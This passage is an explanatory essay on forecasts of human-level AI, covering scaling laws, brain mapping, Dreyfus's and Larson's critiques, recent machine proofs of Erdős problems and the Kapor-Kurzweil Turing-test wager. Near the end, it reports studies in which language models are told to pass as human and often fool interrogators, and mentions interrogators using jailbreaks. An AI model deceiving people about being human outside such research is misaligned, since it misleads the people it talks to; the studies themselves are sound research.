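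In *The New York Review of Books* in 2013, the philosopher Colin McGinn questioned whether thinking is pattern recognition. Recognising a face requires a face in front of you, but people also imagine absent faces, form intentions, do sums and feel pain. McGinn also accused Kurzweil of homunculism, the mistake of explaining a person's mental powers by assigning the same powers to parts of the brain. A neuron that fires in response to one stroke of a letter has not recognised anything in the sense that a reader recognises the letter, so the theory assumes some of what it is meant to explain.

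McGinn's complaint is a good objection to Kurzweil's claim to have explained the mind, but a weaker one to Kurzweil's forecast. A machine might do mental work by a method that makes a poor theory of human thought, and this possibility soon became important.

### Training instead of theory

Large language models, the networks behind most of today's leading AI systems, get their abilities from training rather than from a theory of cognition. Their builders start with a network whose connections have random strengths. They feed it text broken into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Backpropagation then works out how each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. In learning to predict text well over trillions of tokens, the network picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Further training,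 on people's ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions, turns it into a usable assistant.

This is the route that Allen and Greaves called building an equivalent from scratch, and they misjudged its speed. A year after their essay, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an annual image-recognition contest. It put the right label among its five guesses about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for the next-best entry. The training method, backpropagation, had been well known since 1986. The main change was that the team had over a million labelled photographs and two graphics processors, which trained the network in less than a week.

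The complexity brake did not stop them because it applies to understanding, and training a network takes much less understanding than designing a mind by hand. Nobody had to know how a brain distinguishes a leopard from a cheetah. The difficulty returned when people wanted to know how the trained networks worked. Researchers in a field called interpretability now study the networks much as biologists study organisms, and have explained only parts of what they do.

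These events partly settle the dispute over the genome. The code that defines and trains a language model can be a few hundred lines long, while GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable strengths, or parameters. Kurzweil was right that a compact design can grow into something far more complicated. But nearly everything GPT-3 can do came from its training text, so Myers was also right that one can learn little about the result from the design. The training text also helps explain why engineers did not need evolution's 10⁴¹ operations, since people had already written down much of what a mind would otherwise have to discover.

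In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo used the comparison with birds to argue against the sceptics. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* points out that the builders of aeroplanes could ignore much about feathers and air currents. By analogy, Shorty, a character in the essay, suggests that the key variables for AI may be the size of the network and the length of its training. On this view, people should in principle be able to build human-level AI once they can train a network as big as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime. The largest network at the time was about a thousandth the size of the brain.

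We can check part of this condition. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs 10²⁴ operations in that time at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10²⁵ at Kurzweil's original 10¹⁶. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest models of 2025. Training runs passed a human lifetime's worth of computing around 2023, but GPT-4 was not human-level AI. Shorty could reply that GPT-4 was still smaller than a brain, if one parameter counts as one connection. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so outsiders cannot check this.

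Pinker was right that size alone does nothing for an untrained network. But the engineering that gave these networks structure and knowledge was far more generic than his comparison with natural selection suggests, and it kept working as the networks grew. Whether that knowledge amounts to common sense is a separate dispute.

### What scaling laws predict

Since 2020, researchers have been able to say quite precisely how much a bigger network and more text will help. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources spent on training it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early ones, and found regular trends across more than seven orders of magnitude of computing. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave this version:

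L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited resources, since no one can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the error added by having a finite network and finite text. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

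Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14 percent. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes a hundred times the computation, the error falls to about 1.81 and the typical probability rises to about 16 percent. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants, so these figures are only illustrative, but it is well established that steady gains require steeply rising amounts of computation.

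The predictions can be very good. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. This result is much closer to the evidence Kurzweil needed than a chart of chip prices, because it relates computing to a measured property of the software.

That property is error in predicting text, however, and no one can tell from a two-point rise in a probability whether the model can now prove a theorem. In one test in OpenAI's own report, models judged whether a bet had been wise given the odds, ignoring how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and the trend suggested GPT-4 would do worse again, but it got nearly everything right.

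Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called abilities "emergent" when small models lack them and larger ones have them, and collected dozens of apparent cases. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. If an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time, independently, scores 11 percent. At 95 percent per token it scores 60 percent, so a gradual improvement in the underlying skill can produce a sharp rise in the score.

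This makes the jumps less mysterious, but it only partly helps forecasters. To predict when a model will pass a test, they need to know the passing mark and how the model's accuracy on that task depends on its error in predicting text. Researchers usually find this out by training the model.

### How far brain mapping has got

The reverse-engineering that Kurzweil favoured has made real progress without producing a mind. In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, said it was useless to ask for things like the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published one for a piece of mouse visual cortex about that size. The diagram contains some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, and the team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos.

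No one has published a complete wiring diagram of any mammal's brain. A mouse's brain is about 500 cubic millimetres in volume, and a human's is over a million. The largest complete brain maps are of the fruit fly. The FlyWire consortium published one of a female's brain in 2024, with 139,255 neurons, and in 2025 another team released a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000.

The first complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, published in 1986, was of a worm with 302 neurons. The female fly's followed 38 years later, after about nine doublings in the number of neurons mapped, or one every 4.3 years. At that pace, researchers would map a whole mouse brain in the early 2060s and a human one after 2100. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and most of the improvement is recent, so the true dates could be much earlier. But they would have to be many decades earlier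 to support a forecast for 2029.

Kurzweil liked to answer this kind of pessimism with the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its fifteen years, he said, the project had read only 1 percent of the genome and critics thought it was failing, but 1 percent is only seven doublings from 100. The comparison works for mapping the brain, where one can count neurons, but not for understanding it, because nobody knows what 100 percent would be. Myers made this objection in 2010, saying that Kurzweil had no baseline for how much people knew, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning it. Myers also remarked that a penny in the bank will not be a million dollars in twenty years. It would be if it doubled every nine months, so the forecast depends on a rate that Kurzweil had not measured.

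Mapping the connections is also only part of the work, as Allen and Greaves said. Forty years after researchers mapped the worm's wiring, no simulation reproduces everything the worm does, partly because the map does not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. The Human Brain Project, a European programme that grew out of neuroscientist Henry Markram's ambition to simulate a whole human brain, ended in 2023 after ten years without doing so.

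Cannon's point about modelling without understanding has some recent support in brain science, where fitting a model to data has also been faster than explaining the brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simulation of the fly's brain from its wiring and the chemical signals its neurons use, treating every neuron as a simple leak-and-threshold unit. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons the fly needs to begin feeding. The MICrONS researchers relied even less on theory. They trained an artificial neural network on the recordings from mice, and it predicted how neurons would respond to kinds of video that were not in its training data.

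### Hardware trends and software dates

If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the year and largely wrong about the method. He expected the software on time because people would have reverse-engineered the brain by then, and they are nowhere near it, so getting the year right would be a smaller success than it sounds. Moravec's cruder assumption that software keeps pace with hardware has held up better, since backpropagation needed little more than data and faster chips to become useful.

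Software has also improved at a measurable rate. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Allen and Greaves's premise that AI research was not improving exponentially is hard to defend now, though it may have looked reasonable in 2011.

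Their first premise is stronger. Krizhevsky's team won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Nobody could have predicted either date from the price of computing. Cheaper chips also don't account for most of the growth in training. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, while the performance a dollar buys grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Most of the rest came from companies spending more money and training for longer because the results were good, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the hardware trend alone.

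A hardware trend alone is not enough to predict when software will advance. A forecaster today can use a scaling law and a guess about budgets to estimate how well a 2028 model will predict text. To turn that estimate into a date for human-level AI, the forecaster must also assume which abilities come with that level of performance, and so far nobody has a formula for that.

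## Judgment that rules do not capture

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, began writing their criticism half a century apart. Both thought that people use much of their intelligence before there is a problem to solve, when they notice which facts matter and guess what might explain them. They denied that mental work consists of tasks somebody can set and mark, which is what anyone who expects better text prediction to turn into human-level AI assumes. If Dreyfus and Larson are right, the forecasters mistook machines' skill at solving already stated problems for intelligence.

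### The relevance problem

In the 1970s the AI researcher Eugene Charniak wanted a program to answer questions about children's stories. *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998) uses one of these stories as an example. Penny and Janet go to the store to buy presents for Jack's birthday. Janet decides to buy a kite, but Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". Any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new kite, but a program that relies on grammar will conclude that "it" means Jack's old one, because that is the last kite mentioned.

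A programmer can try to give a program what the child knows. A file on birthday parties could record that guests bring presents and usually buy them. The program also needs the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but that rule has no obvious place in a file on birthdays, and it doesn't hold for dollar bills, marbles or cookies. Even these exceptions have limits, since a child can have too many marbles. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, had thought that common sense would take about 100,000 facts. Dreyfus reported that, a generation later, Minsky considered AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on.

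Douglas Lenat began one such project, Cyc, in 1984, and over four decades his team entered tens of millions of rules without giving a machine general common sense. Dreyfus thought such projects fail, however many rules they include, because knowing a fact is different from knowing when it matters. His example was a sentence from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, "The box was in the pen". Knowing how big boxes and pens are, a reader takes the pen to be a child's playpen. But in *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language*, Dreyfus pointed out that the same words whispered in a James Bond film might mean a writing pen, because the context changes what the sizes imply.

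A program therefore needs a way to recognise the context before it can use its facts. If the programmer supplies more facts for that purpose, the program needs a way to determine when those apply, which starts a regress. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their background understanding doesn't consist of facts. Following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, he described it as a set of shared skills for getting around in the world, which people use to pursue their purposes. He concluded that writing this background down as beliefs is "not an infinite task but a task one cannot even begin".

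Dreyfus supported this by describing how people acquire skills. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. A more practised driver listens to the engine, and an expert changes gear without consulting a rule. When programmers ask experts for their rules, he argued, the experts give the rules they learned as beginners, so the program performs like a beginner.

This may be a good description of experts, but it doesn't limit machines as much as Dreyfus supposed, because a machine can sometimes match a human skill by a different method. He said that chess grandmasters recognise thousands of patterns and see the right move. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining some 200 million positions per second.

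### The first-step fallacy

In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Dreyfus saw a recurring error in such forecasts, which he called the first-step fallacy, a name he took from Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success starts a continuous path to the goal, and that only more of the same work remains.

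In 2012 Dreyfus applied the idea to the singularity. He argued that climbing a hill doesn't mean you will reach the sky if you keep going, and he saw no reason to think that AI researchers were making progress towards a mind, or even that one could be built. He also thought believers in the singularity wanted to escape death by turning themselves into information. That wish may explain the forecasts' appeal, but it has no bearing on whether they are true.

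Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, illustrates the fallacy with a monkey that gets slightly closer to the moon by climbing a tree. The comparison works because we know that a 30-metre tree covers less than a ten-millionth of the distance, and that the monkey can't climb past the top. Nobody knows how far AI is from human-level intelligence, or whether its progress will stop before then. Recognising the fallacy therefore removes one reason to believe that human-level AI is near, but gives no reason to believe that it is far off or impossible. Dreyfus could justifiably say in 2012 that earlier successes proved little, but he could not infer from this that there had been no progress.

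A forecast is also less vulnerable to the fallacy when AI has already overcome the obstacles that critics named in advance. Dreyfus named several, so his record is a fair place to check whether this has happened.

### How Dreyfus's predictions turned out

Dreyfus began his attack in 1965 with "Alchemy and AI", a paper for the RAND Corporation that compared AI researchers to alchemists. Papert (1968) responded in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing him of reviving an old game of inventing curious arguments and ridiculing the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

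In the fullest later assessment, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) are kinder to Dreyfus. They class him as an intelligent outsider with no familiarity with AI, and call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. He said that the optimism of the day would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off, and that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language. They also judge that he was often right for the right reasons, because he had explained what makes ambiguity difficult. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, had much better credentials, but they were badly wrong in thinking that ten people might make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts.

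The same assessment finds that Dreyfus took his predictions too far. He wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nobody could yet do anything "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent". By 2014 digital computers could beat every human at chess, translate most passages understandably and win *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay. Dreyfus had not foreseen that researchers would find new methods. He later said that he had never called AI's achievements impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues give this no weight because his 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit.

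By 1998 he was more careful. He said it was "not in principle impossible" for computers to converse in ordinary language, and doubted only that the techniques of the time would ever achieve it. This narrower prediction may well have been correct, because the techniques that eventually worked were different.

### Networks without rules

Dreyfus's main target was software made of hand-written rules. A language model gets its abilities from training, so nobody writes it a rule about duplicate kites. Researchers have tested such models on pronouns much like the one in Charniak's story. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a machine has to say, for example, what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Vid Kocijan and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that several language models had scored above 90 percent by 2019.

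Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two schools of AI research. One, which they associated with logic, took problem-solving as its model of intelligence, and the other, which they associated with statistics, took learning. Dreyfus had doubts about the second school as well as the first. In the 1992 edition of his book on the limits of computers, he argued that a neural network would generalise as people do only if it shared their sense of what is relevant, which might require a human body and human needs.

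Some evidence supports a weaker version of that doubt. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as a comment that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percent, though by much less for the strongest model tested. These models are now old, and even then the failure was only partial. The result suggests that trained networks can be unreliable at judging what is relevant, which is a much smaller defect than being unable to judge it at all.

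So the kite story is no longer an example of something computers cannot do. Dreyfus was right that programmers could not list the background, but he was wrong if he thought no digital computer could acquire a usable substitute for it.

### Larson on problem-solving and abduction

Larson wrote after trained networks had replaced hand-written rules in most AI research, so he needed a different argument. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he says AI enthusiasts since Alan Turing have equated machine intelligence with human intelligence. He told Mind Matters (2021) that Turing thought intelligence "reduces to problem-solving basically". Larson thinks Good and the later forecasters inherited the mistake. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion treats designing a better mind as one more intellectual activity at which a machine could excel, which assumes someone has already specified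 what the designer should aim for.

According to Larson, the forecasters left out abduction, which is inference from a surprising fact to a plausible explanation of it. In the nineteenth century, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished it from deduction and induction. Deduction applies a rule to a case and reaches a conclusion with certainty. If power cuts put the lights out and there is a power cut, then the lights are out. Induction generalises from examples. If the lights went out in the last five storms, we infer that they go out in storms. Abduction would take us from the lights being out to a possible power cut. This is only a guess, since a blown fuse would also put them out.

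Deduction cannot produce the guess, because it draws out only what the premises already contain. Induction extends a pattern in past cases, and in Larson's view it doesn't introduce a new cause to explain a fact. In Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021), the information theorist William Dembski reports Larson's conclusion that combining the two does not produce abduction either. In the 1980s and 1990s, programmers tried to build abduction with abductive logic programming, in which a person lists the possible explanations and the machine works out which would imply the observation. Larson told TechTalks, in *Abductive inference*, that these attempts were reformulations of logic programming, "which is a variant of deduction".

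Probability theory gives a way to weigh explanations, but a way to think of them and to see which evidence matters is still missing. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations equal their earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose fuses blow four times as often as the power fails, so the odds are 4 to 1 against a power cut. You then see that the neighbours' windows are dark, which is certain in a power cut and has a 1 in 100 chance otherwise. The odds are now 100 to 4, or 25 to 1, in favour of a power cut. A computer does this sum easily, but somebody had to think of both explanations and realise that the neighbours' windows were worth a look. Larson's problem is therefore tied to Dreyfus's, because thinking of a good explanation depends on seeing what is relevant.

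Even so, Larson's argument does not show that training cannot produce abduction. Deduction and induction are ways of justifying a conclusion, and training a system by one of them need not limit what the system can do afterward. Evolution, for example, produced people who infer explanations, although it does not infer them itself. To prove his claim, Larson would have to examine what trained networks do as well as how people train them.

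Larson also makes two independent claims: that nobody knows how to program abduction, and that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive, because we don't know how to get there. The second could be true even if machines will one day make excellent guesses. He disputes that such machines are inevitable, but Mind Matters (2021) describes him as having an open mind about whether general AI is possible.

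One of his reviewers makes a stronger claim. Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (2021) bases the claim in its title on underdetermination, the fact that many explanations fit any given set of data. But people face the same problem and still guess well, so underdetermination makes abduction hard without showing that only humans can do it.

### The test of open problems

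Unsolved mathematical problems are a useful test of these claims, since a machine cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found. But researchers have to check that the problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

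Real results followed within months. In May 2026 OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. To measure such abilities under fixed conditions, Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems then open on his site, and he chose 68. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

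Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from September. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another for $247. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five in total, at a cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts at other problems on the list all failed.

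These figures probably understate what the models can do in mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can be a separate and enormous job. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the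 main results have a Lean version. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch.

Some of the results nevertheless solved problems on Bloom's list. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by a human or machine, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. This is a remarkable change in three months, because Bloom had chosen problems whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal.

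### What the proofs show about abduction

Proving an open conjecture usually requires something that is not in the conjecture, such as an intermediate claim or an unexpected construction. Deduction can check such a proposal but helps little in finding it. In Epoch's test, a network trained largely by induction made the proposals and Lean checked them by deduction. This combination closely resembles the one Larson thought inadequate, yet it answered questions that human mathematicians had tried and failed to answer.

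It is harder to judge how inventive the proposals are. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes an earlier result by Astra in group theory as a combination of ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, and attributes it to superhuman patience rather than a profound leap. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Human mathematicians also combine ideas from earlier papers, so the two descriptions are compatible.

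Larson can reply that none of this is abduction in Peirce's sense. Peirce was concerned with explaining surprising facts, whereas an Erdős conjecture is already fully stated and has an exact test of success. Larson distinguished intelligence from problem-solving in 2021, before the results existed, so this reply is more than an excuse. Wrong guesses also do unusually little harm in mathematics. Rejecting them in Lean uses only computing time, so a machine can safely be wrong many times, while a doctor who tests explanations on a patient cannot. But the reply narrows his claim. If machines can find an unforeseen route to a stated goal, the ability they may still lack is noticing, unprompted, that something needs explaining.

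The mathematical results provide almost no evidence about that ability, because people chose the questions. Erdős posed the problems, Bloom decided which 68 were interesting, and OpenAI decided which manuscripts to publish. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem matters. A valid proof also doesn't always help people see what to ask next. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it in the bin.

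The effect on the date of the singularity depends on a distinction that Armstrong and colleagues draw between grind and insight. Grind is work that will reach its goal if people supply enough effort and resources, so its timing is fairly predictable. Insight requires new ideas, so its timing is hard to predict. Forecasts based on hardware trends assume that grind is enough. As an example of insight, Armstrong and colleagues asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians will settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. OpenAI's October release includes a claimed but still unconfirmed partial result on this problem. If such results survive checking, a few hundred or a few thousand dollars of computing can produce some of what looked like insight, which would strengthen the forecasters' case.

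It helps them most where a machine's task has a clear test. Parts of AI research have one, such as making a training run cheaper or reducing a model's error, and a machine that never chose a question could still speed them up. Good's runaway sequence also requires somebody to decide what a better mind should be better at. If people keep making that judgment, each redesign has to wait for them, and the time it takes will not keep halving however fast the machines become at the rest.

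## Bodies, feelings and unwritten knowledge

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because following a proof doesn't require a body or a childhood, whereas ordinary conversation draws on both. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager run by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, and according to *The Million Dollar Long Bet* it was the largest until the investor Warren Buffett made one. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to charity, either to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group Kapor co-founded, if he wins, or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

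### Kapor's case

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) described people as conscious beings who can reflect on themselves and whose bodies shape their lives in countless ways. He argued that perceiving their surroundings and acting on them matters as much to their experience as thinking does, and that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning and limits what they can think. A computer has no body, sense organs or feelings, so Kapor thought it could not have human experiences and that a smart judge could expose it by asking about them.

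He accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, an American college-admission test, or win *Jeopardy!*, because he thought these depended on remembering facts. IBM's Watson did win *Jeopardy!* nine years later. But a judge in a Turing test may ask about art, family, embarrassment or the smell of rain, and may ask how one resembles another.

Kapor's main argument was that a machine could not learn all this by reading. Kurzweil had proposed that machines would acquire much of their knowledge from scanned books and other printed matter. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that book learning builds on it. Most of what they know about physical, perceptual and emotional life is tacit, meaning that they use it but cannot fully put it into words. Nobody has written it down, so a machine that learned from books would lack it, and a good judge would notice.

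Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, illustrated it with riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers towards the fall, and the curve that restores balance has a radius of v²/(g × tan θ), where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle of lean. At a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 7 metres at half that speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

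Kapor also distrusted the plan to copy the brain. The brain works closely with the hormones that regulate emotion, and he thought nobody knew whether information processing adequately described what it does. He expected scientists to abandon the idea of the brain as a computer, as they had abandoned the older idea of the brain as a telephone switchboard.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling. He agreed that most experience does not come from books, but he expected machines to have bodies, real or virtual. They would learn by dealing directly with people and by observing huge numbers of human interactions online.

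He also agreed about emotion, and called responding to it properly the most complex thing people do. He expected this ability to be the main target of reverse engineering. He did not see hormones as an obstacle, because the system that produces them is orders of magnitude simpler than the brain and carries information slowly. He set aside the question whether a machine could really be conscious, since a Turing test measures only performance.

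Kurzweil himself thought a machine would need more than human intelligence to pass the Turing test, because it must invent a life story and defend it under questioning, which is harder than describing a real life. If he is right, a machine could fail the test and still be as intelligent as a person.

In his answer about bodies, Kurzweil accepts Kapor's premise that print is not enough. Systems trained mostly on text, with no body or childhood, later became good at passing for people, which neither man had expected.

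### The rules of the wager

Alan Turing described his test in 1950 but left most of the details open. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) fills them in. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his nominee, and a third member chosen by those two. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who are unknown to the judges and compete with the computer to seem human.

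Three judges each interview all four candidates by text message for two hours per candidate, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may lie about their lives. The judges and foils must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, whether an implant or an external computer.

To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must classify it as human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils. For example, a computer ranked 2, 3 and 4 has a median of 3, so it meets the second condition if at least two foils have medians of 3 or lower.

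With only three judges, luck matters. Suppose each judge independently has a 20 percent chance of mistaking the computer for a human. The chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10 percent. A poor imitator would meet the first condition in about one trial in ten, though the ranking makes a lucky pass less likely. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil may call for sessions before 2029 if he raises the money, so this gap could help decide who wins.

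### The tests since 2002

In 2014 the organisers of a London event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of its judges in five-minute chats. Kurzweil tried it, judged it typical of chatbots at the time, and pointed readers to the rules he and Kapor had agreed on. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

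The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have since produced much stronger evidence. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they gave each interrogator five minutes with one hidden partner. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They judged real people to be human 67 percent of the time, so GPT-4 was still less convincing than a person.

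Turing's design is harder for the machine, because the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time and has to pick the human. Jones and Bergen released results from such a test in 2025 and published the peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026. In their study, 126 students and 158 paid online participants took turns as interrogator and human witness. They analysed 1,023 games, which had a five-minute limit and a median length of eight messages.

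The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also told some models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With this persona, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 percent of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time. Without it, the figures were 36 and 38 percent. Interrogators chose GPT-4o, another OpenAI model tested without a persona, 21 percent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, at 23 percent. GPT-4o could do far more than ELIZA, so a low score in this test is poor evidence of low intelligence.

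The researchers chose the persona after trying five prompts. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what appearing human-like requires. A shy persona also makes it easier for a model to pass as human for five minutes, because short, guarded answers are in character.

Jones and Bergen ran a fifteen-minute version with 205 new online participants to test whether more time would help people identify the machines. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The 396 games had a median of 22 messages per conversation. Dolan reports that GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent.

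| | Five-minute tests | Fifteen-minute test | The wager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview time | 5 minutes, shared by two witnesses | 15 minutes, shared by two witnesses | 2 hours for each candidate |
| Candidates | one human, one machine | one human, one machine | three humans, one machine |
| Judges | students and paid online participants | paid online participants | three people appointed by a committee |
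| Passing mark | judges do no better than chance | judges do no better than chance | two of three judges fooled, plus the ranking condition |
| Best machine | GPT-4.5, 73 percent | GPT-5, 59 percent | no result yet |

The fall from 73 to 59 percent can't be attributed to time alone, because the model also changed. LLaMa-3.1 gives a better comparison. Online participants chose it 65 percent of the time in five-minute games and 56 percent in fifteen-minute games. The difference may be due to chance, but if the win rate fell nine points each time the game length tripled, LLaMa-3.1 would win about 40 percent of two-hour games.

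Other studies have found no clear effect of length. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games and found that longer conversations were not consistently easier to judge. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), length made no significant difference to whether people could spot AI-written group discussions, though they read the discussions instead of questioning anyone. None of this evidence comes from conversations near the length of the wager's two-hour interviews, which would each run to about 176 messages at the pace of the fifteen-minute games.

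A determined judge may be more likely to expose the machine than a long interview. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there is no single Turing test, and borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one witness was a machine, but most were friendly, and they made small talk in 61 percent of games. The few who typed nonsense or used jailbreaks (messages designed to make a model abandon its instructions) were the most accurate. A judge with two hours could try both, although a builder who expected these tactics could train the machine to respond as a puzzled human would.

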